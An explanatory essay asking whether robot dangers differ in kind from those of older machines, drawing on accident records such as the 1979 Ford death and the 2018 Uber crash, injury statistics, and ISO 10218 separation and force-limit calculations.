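# Do the dangers of robots differ in kind from those of factories, chemical plants, control systems and weapons?

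## What would count as a difference in kind?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do, and acts physically on the world. Robots weld car bodies, carry goods through warehouses, pick fruit, assist surgeons and, in several armed forces, carry weapons. They also hurt people, mostly by crushing, striking, burning or electrocuting them, as factory machines do. Robot safety, the branch of engineering that tries to prevent these injuries, grew out of older work on factory machines, chemical plants, aircraft and railways. People disagree about how far that work applies to robots. Some think a robot is just another dangerous machine. Others think a machine that moves among the public, chooses its own actions and behaves in ways nobody specified is dangerous in a new way.

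### Five classes that overlap

Robots can be compared with four older artefacts. A power press is a factory machine that drives a heavy ram down onto sheet metal to stamp out parts, and it can crush a hand. An ammonia works is a chemical plant with a large stock of toxic gas, which a leak can spread over a neighbourhood. An automated control system runs the trains on London's Docklands Light Railway. A rifle is a weapon and, unlike the other three, is designed to injure. The example robot, from *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), is a mobile machine that does jobs in a warehouse and might run into obstacles, fall down the stairs or drop what it is carrying.

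These classes overlap. A welding arm on a car line is both a robot and factory machinery. So were the first robots at General Motors, which, according to The New York Review of Books, did die casting, the nasty job of pouring molten metal into steel dies and taking out the red-hot part. For a while, manufacturers avoided the word "robot". In Science for the People's *The New Robots*, Robert Glorio of the manufacturer AMF Versatran recalled that virtually all the companies in the trade had insisted on calling their machines "electro-mechanical handling devices" or something equally harmless.

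Some weapons, too, meet the definition of a robot given above. A homing missile does, because it senses the heat or radar echo of its target, computes a course and moves its fins to follow it. A driverless train also meets the definition, and so, at a stretch, does a digital thermostat wired to a boiler. Some of these machines have been in use for decades without being called robots, so anyone who claims that robots are dangerous in a new way has to say which robots they mean.

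### What happens inside a robot

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an autonomous machine works as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A drone with a barometer, for example, senses the air pressure and works out its altitude from it, correcting for temperature and weather. Working out the altitude is the understanding step, which turns raw readings into something more abstract. The readings and conclusions together make up the drone's "world model", which it uses to decide what to do, such as climb. It then acts, which changes its situation, the sensors register the change, and the cycle starts again. With a plain power press, a person does the first three steps and the machine does only the last.

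A machine is autonomous if it can choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. Both the Docklands trains and self-driving cars are autonomous in this sense. On the Docklands railway, barriers keep people off the track and a signalling system controls the traffic, and McDermid and colleagues credit such railways with good safety records. A self-driving car has neither advantage, and its surroundings are complicated, changing and only partly detected by its sensors. Its goal is also vaguer than a train's. A person told to drive from York to London fills in many details on the way, and in an autonomous car the engineers have to hand those details over to the machine.

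Often they do it with a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The usual example is a pedestrian detector. Its developers don't specify what a pedestrian looks like, but train the software on many images and hope it will also recognise people who weren't in them. Learned components can do the understanding, the deciding or both, alongside conventional software.

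Splitting the cycle up helps to locate an error. McDermid and colleagues separate mistakes in the world model from decisions that would be bad even if the world model were perfect. Both occurred in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Macrae (2022) summarises the crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* and mentions no broken part. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her (vehicle, bicycle, "other"). With each change it lost the use of the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. This was a mistake in the world model. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a programmed delay held back any emergency action for a full second, because Uber wanted to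 screen out false alarms and reduce violent braking. By then the world model was good enough, so this second mistake was a bad decision.

### The vocabulary of safety

A hazard is a condition or source of energy that can lead to harm, such as the raised ram of the press, the ammonia in the tank, or the momentum of a loaded warehouse robot. Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Gleirscher and Kugele treat the two words as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because a safety measure can reduce the risk without changing the hazard. For example, a robot arm swings just as hard with a fence round it, but is less likely to hit somebody. If the arm would hit somebody once in ten years without the fence and once in a thousand years with it, and the blow would be equally bad either way, the fence reduces the risk a hundredfold.

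No useful machine is free of risk. According to Gleirscher and Kugele, British and Australian regulations count a system as safe once the cost of reducing its risks further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A safety function is an action meant to prevent harm, such as stopping a motor when somebody opens a gate. It usually works by putting the machine into a safe state, a condition in which it can harm no one. Cutting the power often does this for a press, but not for a drone above a crowd.

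A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. McDermid and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that helps residents of a retirement home and is physically identical to one in a factory. The hazards differ because the residents are frail, while the factory workers are trained, so the factory's safety case does not carry over to the home.

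### Degree, kind and four tests

Two dangers differ in degree when one is more of the other, and in kind when no amount of scaling turns one into the other. A press with twice the force crushes harder, and the engineer responds by strengthening the same guard. An ammonia leak differs in kind from a crushed hand because even the best press guard does not stop gas. Macrae makes the same distinction when he writes that autonomous and intelligent systems might introduce new risks or amplify existing ones.

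A difference in kind is not necessarily more serious than a difference in degree. An entirely new type of injury that affected one person a decade would be a difference in kind, but it would do far less harm than a thousand extra crushing deaths a year, which would be a difference only in degree. The distinction determines whether it makes sense to tighten existing rules and methods or to invent new ones.

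"Are robots different in kind?" is still too blunt a question, because a danger has several parts and they can come apart. Four tests take them one at a time:

1. Harm: does the robot cause a type or size of injury that other artefacts cannot?
2. Cause: does the harm arise by a route that is absent elsewhere?
3. Method: does established safety engineering fail even when engineers extend it?
4. Responsibility: do the usual ways of assigning blame break down?

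The harm test depends partly on physics. A robot arm with 100 kilograms of moving parts travelling at 2 metres a second carries ½ × 100 × 2² = 200 joules of kinetic energy. A crane load of the same mass and speed carries the same energy and could cause the same injury. To show a difference in kind by this test, someone would have to identify an injury, or a number of simultaneous injuries, that robots can cause and no press, plant, control system or weapon can.

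The cause test is hard to apply because it requires deciding what counts as a route to harm. Gleirscher and Kugele observe that a mobile robot can kill without any of its components failing, for instance if it can't stop early enough for something that moves. They add that one may or may not class this inability as a design fault. Much of the disagreement about robots involves this choice. Someone who classes the inability as a fault will see a design error, which is an old route to harm, while someone who doesn't will see a machine that worked as built and still killed a person.

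In the method test the word "extend" carries most of the weight. Engineers have always had to adapt their methods to new machines, so the need for adaptation proves little. A "yes" requires that the adapted method still not work. (McDermid and colleagues expect a "no", since they hold that autonomy leaves the established processes standing though in need of supplement.)

Responsibility for a death breaks down only if everyone involved did what anyone could reasonably ask of them, or if the law has no category for the thing that caused it. It does not break down just because many parties may be at fault. In the Tempe case, investigators could name people and firms. The operator had been looking away from the road, and Uber had no formal safety plan for its testing. Whether "product" is the right category for a robot is a separate legal dispute.

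The tests favour the sceptic in one respect, because they compare robots with all other artefacts together, so a single precedent anywhere is enough for a "no". Showing that a robot does something no press can do is not enough if an airliner's autopilot already does it. A critic could fairly object that this makes the tests too strict, because every ingredient of a danger might have a precedent even though no earlier machine had combined them. Whether a new combination of old ingredients amounts to a new kind is a central question that the tests alone do not settle.

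### A robot arm and a power press

The tests give different results when a robot arm is compared with the power press. The two do not differ in the harm they cause. The press can crush a hand in its die, the robot arm can crush a worker against a fixture, and a surgeon would struggle to tell the injuries apart.

Whether a robot arm causes injury in a different way from a press depends on the arm. The ram of a press travels up and down one line, and the dangerous place is the gap under it. An arm can reach any point within a large volume, and it may stand still for a minute, waiting for a signal from another machine, and then swing. A worker who thinks it has stopped may walk into its path. This makes the arm more dangerous than the press, but the route to injury is not new, because a press can also start unexpectedly. If the arm has a camera and a learned component that picks parts out of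 a bin, the software may mistake a gloved hand for a part. That route is new compared with a plain press, which does not identify objects at all. It is harder to say whether it is new compared with every other artefact, since automatic systems were acting on faulty readings of the world long before robots had cameras.

The old method of protecting people from both the press and the arm is to keep them away from the moving parts. A fence with a gate that cuts the power does this about as well for the arm as for the press. If engineers remove the fence so that the arm can hand things to people, they have to extend the method, for example by limiting the arm's speed and force. If those limits work, the arm's danger still does not differ in kind on the test of method. It is much less clear how the old methods would help if safety depends on the camera never mistaking a hand for a part.

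An employer who removes the guard from a press is to blame for any resulting injury, and so is one who props open the gate of a robot cell. If the robot is an arm guided by a camera, responsibility may also fall on the firm that assembled its training images, and perhaps on another that updated its software. This adds more responsible parties, but it is not obvious that they are of a new kind.

Whether a robot arm's dangers differ in kind from a press's depends on the criterion. The harm does not differ in kind, but its cause does. For method and responsibility, the answer depends on whether the arm is fenced off and whether any part of its behaviour was learned.

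### Asimov and the "just a machine" view

The novelist Isaac Asimov gave the best-known statement of the view that a robot is just a machine. The word "robot" entered the language through the Czech writer Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots overthrow humanity, and magazines printed much the same story for years afterwards. Asimov, who started writing about robots in 1939, was bored with it. In a 1990 passage that Macrae places at the head of his article, Asimov says that he saw robots as machines, though advanced ones: "They might be dangerous but surely safety factors would be built in." He allows that these precautions could be inadequate or fail under unexpected stresses, but says that engineers would learn something from each failure for the next model.

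Asimov had been saying this for some time. Brown (2012), in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death*, quotes a 1980 essay in which he wanted the robot "engineered to meet certain safety standards as any other machine should". Renstrom, in *Isaac Asimov’s Robot Visions Is Truly Visionary*, quotes another essay, which uses the example of a power saw that occasionally cuts off a limb. People respond by fitting safety devices to the saw, and Asimov thought it obvious that they would develop similar devices for robots.

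Isaac Asimov invented the Three Laws of Robotics for his fiction in 1942. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with either of the other two. In *Isaac Asimov And The Three Laws* (1981), a guest commentary for the home-computing magazine Compute!, he says the Laws apply "to every tool that human beings use", and gives a knife as an example. It must be safe to use, so it has a handle. It must be effective, so it has a sharp edge, as far as safety allows. It must last, so its maker chooses tough material, as far as safety and effectiveness allow. He then applies the Laws to the Constitution of the United States.

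Asimov's analogy between knives and robots is a good description of designers' aims, but it is weaker on whom the safeguards protect. Asimov says a knife has a handle because nobody would use a knife that cut off their own fingers. That safeguard protects the person holding the knife, while the First Law of Robotics protects every human being. A rifle easily meets the knife's standard because it can be safe for the person firing it, but it is designed to harm other people, which the First Law forbids. *On Laws of Robotics* makes this point about military robots, whose funders want to find ways of harming the people on "the other side".

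The other weakness is that the First Law depends on the same sensing, understanding and deciding that might go wrong. A knife's handle works whatever the knife is cutting, but the First Law works only if the robot can recognise a human being, foresee an injury and choose a different action. Asimov's stories are largely about this problem. In the one where all three Laws first appear together, a robot heads into danger under orders, retreats to save itself, resumes the order once it is safe, and keeps repeating this until a man puts himself at risk and the First Law takes over. Since nothing in the robot has broken, one can read the story as evidence against the "just a machine" view, or the behaviour as an ordinary design fault of the kind Asimov expected engineers to learn from.

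Asimov pictured failures that always yield useful experience. Macrae shares that hope but calls the picture "aspirational", and his article is about what it would take to achieve it. In *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, a paper on workplace safety, Murashov, Hearl and Howard still start from Asimov's First Law and ask how well it has fared.

Asimov's answer is that robots combine familiar dangers in a new way, and that the engineering that made older machines tolerable will, with some extension, make robots tolerable too. The opposing answer is that a machine that perceives, chooses and learns can hurt people in ways no earlier machine could, and that the old ways of preventing harm and assigning blame will fail with it.

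## How have robots killed and injured people so far?

Both answers imply something about how robots hurt people, and there are now more than four decades of accidents to check them against.

### Three early deaths

On 25 January 1979 a robot killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. The robot was a one-ton vehicle that fetched parts from tall storage racks. Williams had climbed into the racks to get parts by hand when the robot's arm hit him from behind, killing him instantly. Accounts differ on why he was there. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) mentions a problem with the automated inventory system, while the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says he went because the robot was slow. The robot kept working for half an hour before anyone found him. His family sued, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanisms,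 not even a warning noise. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, to pay them $10 million.

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Unhooking the fence around the arm would have cut the power, but Urada climbed over it. According to Posch, he then set the robot off by accident while it was in manual mode, and the arm crushed him. His colleagues could not help because they did not know that opening the fence would stop the robot.

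The third death happened in July 1984, at a small Michigan firm that supplied the car industry. A robot there took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and put them into a press, in a 27-step cycle that took about a minute. Its operator was 34, had 15 years' experience of die casting and had finished a week's robot training on 1 July. Three weeks later he went inside the safety rail while the robot was running. He had an air hose with him, so he may have wanted to clear scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post, which the company had put up as a safety measure to stop the arm from swinging too far. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest until his heart stopped, and he died in hospital five days later.

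Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, suggest that the main cause may have been the man's own behaviour, since he had been warned not to go in. But they also describe gaps of 19 and 32 inches at the ends of the rail, and say that neither he nor the managers had noticed the danger between the post and the back of the robot. They compare his death with four in Japan and find that in all five cases an experienced worker got past a safety measure to fix a problem, and the robot struck from behind and pressed the worker against other equipment.

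The US Centers for Disease Control described the 1984 death in *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985). The report calls it the first documented robot-related death in the country, based on the information available to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal institute that researches workplace injuries. Williams had in fact died more than five years earlier. NIOSH knew of the 1984 case only because the county coroner had volunteered a report to a scheme for deaths involving consumer products, which passed work-related cases on. The institute could easily miss a death that nobody reported this way, and that is probably what happened with Williams, though the CDC does not mention him. NIOSH's later work puts the first death in 1979.

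### Four counts of robot accidents

Researchers have since tried to count robot accidents systematically, mostly by searching old reports for keywords. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses the national census of fatal work injuries. Layne searched it for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each description to check that a robot was involved. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) uses the severe injury reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers insurance claims, 85% of which involved a week or less off work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and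 Lim, 2021) covers Korean accidents collected from government statistics and investigation reports.

| Study | Place and period | Cases | Involving mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | US, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents with severe injuries | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 injury claims | 64 (6%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 injuries to operators | – |

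Even the number of deaths is uncertain. In a press release announcing its new robotics centre, NIOSH (2017) gave 61 robot-related deaths for 1992–2015. Layne, who works for the same institute, covered two more years and found only 41. Like Layne's count, the 61 came from keyword searches of the census, according to *OSHA in the age of robotics* (Paraventi, 2019). Layne does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is the case-by-case check in the later count, which excluded, for example, deaths where the description mentioned a robot only as part of the worker's usual duties.

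Layne believes that the true number of deaths may also be higher than 41. The census has no code for robots, so Layne could find a case only if its written description included one of the search terms. Layne says that other terms, such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot", might have turned up more cases.

### How the accidents happened

Of the 41 deaths in Layne's data, 34 (83%) involved stationary robots. In 32 (78%), the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 workers died during maintenance. Where the type of maintenance was recorded, it was mostly unjamming the robot, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 42% of the deaths before 2005 and 73% of those after. The descriptions also became more detailed, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that maintenance became more dangerous.

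The Korean accidents look similar. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance, 46% during normal operation and 11% during installation or preparation. "Normal operation" is a loose label, since typical cases include a worker removing a stray object without stopping the robot properly, or checking the products while it ran. So most people were hurt when they went close to the robot to deal with an interruption to the routine.

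Lee and colleagues trace 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area, and conclude that risk assessments should pay more attention to operators' personal traits. Their method sorts direct causes into unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions, but many accidents involve both. The Michigan operator's death could be classed as either, because he went past the rail and the rail had gaps in it.

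In the severe injury reports, Sanders and colleagues found that stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly fractured legs and feet, presumably because a low vehicle reaches those first. In Korea, 52% of the accidents trapped or crushed part of the body and 36% were collisions. Hands and fingers were injured most often, followed by the head and face.

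The Ohio claims add a large number of minor injuries, mostly cuts and bruises. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting a robot component, and a tenth from falls, slips and trips. In 202 of the claims the robot's power was off and it hurt the worker as any heavy object could, so better software would not have prevented the injury.

### Robots compared with all machinery

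*Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines, United States, 1992–2010* (Marsh and Fosbroke, 2015) used the same census as Layne and counted 14,625 deaths involving machines, or about 770 a year. Layne's 41 deaths over 26 years average 1.6 a year. On these figures, robots cause roughly one in 500 machine deaths.

This comparison makes robots look safer than it should, because most of the 770 deaths have nothing to do with the places where robots work. Tractors account for 29% of the deaths and forklifts for 10%. A closer comparison is with stationary machines in manufacturing, which killed 494 people between 2003 and 2010, or about 62 a year. Layne found 32 robot-related deaths in manufacturing, about 1.2 a year, which is roughly one in 50 of the deaths from stationary machines. This share is rough because the periods differ and a few of the 32 deaths may have involved mobile robots.

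Even this ratio does not show whether a robot is more or less dangerous than the machine beside it. That depends on how long people spend near each. If robots account for 2% of the deaths and for a share *h* of the hours that workers spend near stationary machines, then a robot is 0.02/*h* times as dangerous, hour for hour, as the average machine:

- If *h* is 0.5%, robots are four times as dangerous as the average.
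- If *h* is 2%, they are equally dangerous.
- If *h* is 10%, they are one-fifth as dangerous.

Neither study measured *h*. Marsh and Fosbroke give death rates per 100,000 full-time workers, but those count everyone in an industry, including people who never go near a machine. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish figure that comes closer to *h*, one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, but it doesn't account for hours and it describes the robots of half a century ago.

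The trend in robot deaths is also hard to interpret. Deaths from stationary machines of all kinds fell by 56% between 1992 and 2010, while robot deaths rose slightly, from 19 in the first half of Layne's period to 22 in the second. Over roughly the same years, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed that trend, deaths per robot probably fell substantially, but Layne has no count of robots in use to confirm this.

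In Ohio, robot-related claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have contributed, and they may be right, but the number of claims also depends on how many people work near robots, which may have changed. Carr (2023), in *Robotics research in other industries*, presents Layne's figures under the heading that traditional robots have a good safety record. That is fair if it means that robots kill few people in total, but the data do not support the claim that working beside a robot is safer than working beside another machine.

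### Injuries that robots prevent

All these counts leave out the people who were not hurt because a robot did the job. For example, molten metal might burn ten workers a year at a foundry. If installing robots cuts the burns to two a year but the robots injure one person, the statistics on robot accidents will show one additional injury, although total injuries have fallen from ten to three. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* gives some real tasks where this kind of reduction is plausible, such as using robots to inspect offshore oil rigs while people stay on shore.

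In 1986 Sanderson and colleagues could find no scientific data on how much safer workers became when robots took over their tasks. Suresh and colleagues summarise some of the evidence that has appeared since. A German study linked exposure to robots with a 4% decline in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% decline in disability. In a review of 63 cases where small manufacturers had adopted robots as health and safety measures, automation mostly reduced the strains that lead to muscle and joint disorders. Research on developing countries found that injury rates rose in the early years after industries brought in robots, and fell later as safety regulation took effect.

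These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Disability and physical strain build up over years, whereas someone can lose a finger on the robot's first day. A factory could have more accidents in its first year with robots and fewer worn-out backs after ten. The 63 cases also come from firms that chose robots to make work safer, and a firm that buys them only to raise output might not get the same benefit. So robots can reduce injuries overall, but how much and how soon seem to depend on the workplace and the rules it follows.

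### Mobile robots and humanoids

In 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old man at a water-bottling company in Washington State. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes what investigators think happened. The forklift's sensors detected an obstruction, so it stopped and sounded an alarm. The man went to remove a piece of plastic from the forks without pressing the emergency stop, and was probably bending or kneeling where the forklift could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work as designed, and the forks came down on him.

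This robot moved about freely and had sensors to protect people, yet the accident resembles the earlier ones. A worker approached a stopped machine to clear a fault, and it started again. Unlike the earlier machines, the forklift restarted because its sensors registered a clear path, so its perception of its surroundings was part of the cause.

Schoonover and colleagues also describe two accidents in which demolition robots crushed one worker against a wall and another worker's foot. The operators used remote controls, and in the first case the control bumped against the machine and set it moving. By the definition used here, a remote-controlled machine that makes no decisions is hardly a robot. Accident statistics often include such machines because people call them robots, which makes it even harder to tell from the totals how dangerous autonomy is.

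More recent deaths appear in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot". For example, in February 2024 a robot arm crushed an employee, who died of chest injuries. The results also include a death from natural causes in April 2023, so each entry needs to be read individually.

The four studies cannot show whether a humanoid robot has seriously injured or killed anyone. Their most recent data end in 2022, and they classify robots by whether they are fixed or mobile, or by the work they do, not by body shape. A worker hurt by a humanoid would at best be recorded as a case involving a mobile robot, so the lack of a humanoid category is not evidence that humanoids are safe.

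A humanoid robot that stands on two legs has to keep its balance, and it may fall on somebody. If it weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases 70 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules, nearly three times the energy of the robot arm in the earlier example. This could easily break bones, as could a falling filing cabinet of the same weight and height.

### The harm test

So far robots have caused the same kinds of injury as other machines, including crush injuries, blows, fractures and amputations. Of Layne's 41 deaths, 25 fitted an existing census category for people caught in running machinery. The census had no code for robots as a cause of injury, but the injuries themselves required no new code. NIOSH lists mental stress among the emerging risks of working near robots, including workers' distrust of the machines and fear for their jobs. Older machines have caused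 those too. On the test of harm, then, the record matches what the sceptics expected. But nearly all of these robots worked separately, so the record does not rule out a larger kind of accident, in which many robots hurt people at once.

The record is much less informative about autonomous robots. Layne thinks most of the 41 deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which usually repeat a programmed movement inside a fence or cage. Such a robot can rarely hurt anyone until somebody goes in, which helps explain why maintenance is so prominent in the record. Service robots share corridors and other spaces with people, so isolating workers can no longer be the main safeguard, as Murashov and colleagues point out. They add that bad weather or poor light can lead these robots to respond wrongly. A fenced arm that doesn't respond to its surroundings can't make that mistake, so we can't learn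 about it from data on fenced arms, however many years the data cover.

The people at risk are changing too. The US census covers only people who die at work, so it would exclude a pedestrian such as Elaine Herzberg, whom the Uber test car killed in 2018, or a patient injured during robotic surgery. As robots move into streets, hospitals and homes, more of the people they might hurt will be outside the workplace statistics, and few will have had a week's training.

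Some of the old experience should still apply. People will keep clearing jams without switching the machine off, and the forklift death suggests that they will do this with mobile robots too. An engineer could use Layne's cases to plan for that, but not to estimate how often a learned component will fail to recognise a person in front of it.

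## Do guards, emergency stops and force limits work for robots among people?

A robot that hands parts to a worker or walks along a hospital corridor has no fence, so something else has to keep it from hurting anyone. Most substitutes slow the robot down or stop it, which works only if a slow or stationary robot is safe.

### Design, guards and warnings

Designers of factory machinery use three kinds of protection in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they put a guard or a protective device between the hazard and people. They then address any remaining risk with warnings, instructions and training. The order comes from ISO 12100, a general machine-safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The EU's new Machinery Regulation keeps this order, and ISO (2025) asks for the same three steps in its standard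 for robot manufacturers.

On a power press, a designer might narrow the gap under the ram until a finger can't get in. If the job needs a wider gap, the designer can fit a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that stops the ram when a hand breaks one of them. Warning signs come last because they depend most on how people behave. They help only if people remember them at the right moment, while a narrow gap protects even a tired worker. The Michigan operator who died in 1984 entered the robot's work area despite a warning and a week's training.

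Designers can't easily remove the hazard from a robot arm, because buyers want the strength, speed and reach that make it dangerous. For decades, safety therefore depended mainly on fences that kept people away from the arm. When people have to work inside the fence, for example to teach the robot a new movement, the usual rule limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second. The worker also holds a switch that must stay half-pressed for the arm to move. Releasing the switch or clenching it in fright stops the arm.

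### How reliable a safety function must be

A gate that cuts the power can fail, for instance if a switch contact welds shut. Engineers grade safety functions by performance level (PL), a scale from a (least strict) to e (strictest) based on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. At PL d, that probability is between one in ten million and one in a million, which roughly matches level 2 on the safety integrity scale that chemical plants use.

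ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition generally required PL d for every robot. The 2025 edition still requires it for most robots but accepts PL b for small, weak ones, whose moving parts weigh at most 10 kilograms, exert at most 50 newtons and travel at no more than 250 millimetres a second. Such a robot carries at most about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 10 × 0.25²), compared with 200 joules for the larger arm described earlier.

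These probabilities are small, but the failures add up across many robots. A company with 1,000 robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, has 6 million robot-hours a year. If every gate switch only just met PL d, about six would fail dangerously each year. Somebody would get hurt only if they relied on a faulty switch before anyone noticed the fault, so the company might reasonably accept the risk.

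The calculation works for a gate switch because the gate is either open or shut, and a switch that signals the wrong state has failed. But a robot can fail to recognise a person even when its camera is working perfectly, and the failure rate of the camera's electronics doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Keeping a safe distance

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 listed four ways for people and robots to share a space, but gave little detail. A separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, added the detail in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes most of it.

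In the simplest method, the monitored stop, the robot stands still with its power on while a person is in its space, and a safety function cuts the power if it moves. Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 no longer counts this as a form of collaboration, only as a safety function. That seems sensible, since the person and the robot are taking turns. The new edition also adds a restart interlock, which keeps a stopped robot still until somebody deliberately resets it. An interlock like this might have saved the man in Washington State whose driverless forklift resumed work when he cleared its forks, but the standard does not cover the mobility of driverless trucks.

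Three methods remain. In hand guiding, a worker leads the arm directly. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but tries to make the contact harmless. Speed and separation monitoring lets both of them move, provided the robot can always stop before they meet. The required gap is

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + A

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to detect the person and react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, B is its braking distance, and A is an allowance for errors in measuring positions and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before it responds.

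Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the standard assumption, and the robot approaches at 1.0 metre a second. It takes 0.3 seconds to stop, brakes over 0.15 metres and needs allowances of 0.30 metres. The gap then depends heavily on the detection time:

| Part of the gap | Detection in 0.1 s | Detection in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 0.64 m | 1.28 m |
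| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m | 0.50 m |
| Robot brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Required gap | 1.19 m | 2.23 m |

If engineers set the gap at 1.19 metres and detection takes 0.5 seconds, the person and the robot collide before the robot starts to brake. They are closing at 2.6 metres a second, so they meet after 0.46 seconds.

Published calculations also show that the required separation depends heavily on how quickly the robot reacts and stops. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot that takes 0.53 seconds to react and stop needs 0.85 metres of separation just to allow for the person's walking. The robot in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) moves much faster, at 5 metres a second, but it reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second, so it needs only 0.24 metres before allowances for sensor error.

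The gap needed also depends on the person's speed. For a child running at 3 metres a second, it would be 1.75 metres in the first case, so a system that is safe among walking adults may not be safe in a school.

### When a learned component does the detecting

Factories usually monitor the separation between people and a robot with a light curtain around the robot, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). This is crude because the robot stops whenever someone crosses the curtain, even if they are far from the arm. A system that continuously tracks people's positions can let the robot work with somebody only about 0.2 metres away. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses learned components to locate people in the workspace, and the robot then moves as fast as their distance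 allows.

T_r is hard to determine for a learned detector. The maker of a light curtain can measure its longest response time, and the curtain responds in the same way to everyone who blocks its beams. A learned detector might find most people in a tenth of a second but take much longer to find somebody kneeling behind a box. It might also miss that person altogether, in which case no gap would be large enough.

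Checking repeatedly for people helps less than one might expect. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector misses a person in one picture out of a hundred. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the same person in four pictures in a row only once in 100 million times. But successive pictures show the person in the same coat and light, so a detector that misses the person in one picture will probably miss them in the next.

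If the robot in the example above waited one second for more evidence before stopping, as Uber's test car did, the gap would have to be 2.6 metres longer. But without any delay, the robot might stop for every shadow, and its owner might be tempted to switch the monitoring off.

Cameras may still qualify as safety components in the future. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* observes that a device's working principle often rules it out, but that technologies which once failed the requirements may meet them some years later. Meanwhile, a designer can use the camera for planning and a simpler sensor with a known response time, such as a laser scanner, for emergency braking. This loses some of the benefit of tracking people closely, and simple sensors also have blind spots, as the forklift death suggests.

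### Limiting the force of a collision

Power and force limiting, the method that allows contact, relies on pain thresholds for 29 regions of the body. These come from ISO/TS 15066, and the 2025 edition keeps them in an annex. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standard distinguishes between a bump, after which the body part can recoil, and a clamping contact that it can't escape.

Engineers turn the force limit into a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. They treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k. If the maximum force it can take is F, it can absorb F²/(2k) of energy, and the robot must move slowly enough to deliver no more than that.

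Suppose a person's chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 280 newtons for brief contact. It can absorb 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules before reaching that limit. If the larger arm, with an effective mass of 100 kilograms, hits it, the reduced mass of the two is (100 × 40) / (100 + 40) ≈ 29 kilograms. The arm then has to stay below √(2 × 1.6 / 29) ≈ 0.33 metres a second, about a sixth of its original 2 metres a second. Hartmann and colleagues therefore expect that separation monitoring or a fence will often work better for faster applications.

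A calculation like this covers the arm but may not cover what the arm is holding. If the arm presses a flat pad of 10 square centimetres against skin with 50 newtons, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on a knife point of 1 square millimetre produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. A robot can therefore meet the force limit and still stab someone, which is why the standard also limits pressure.

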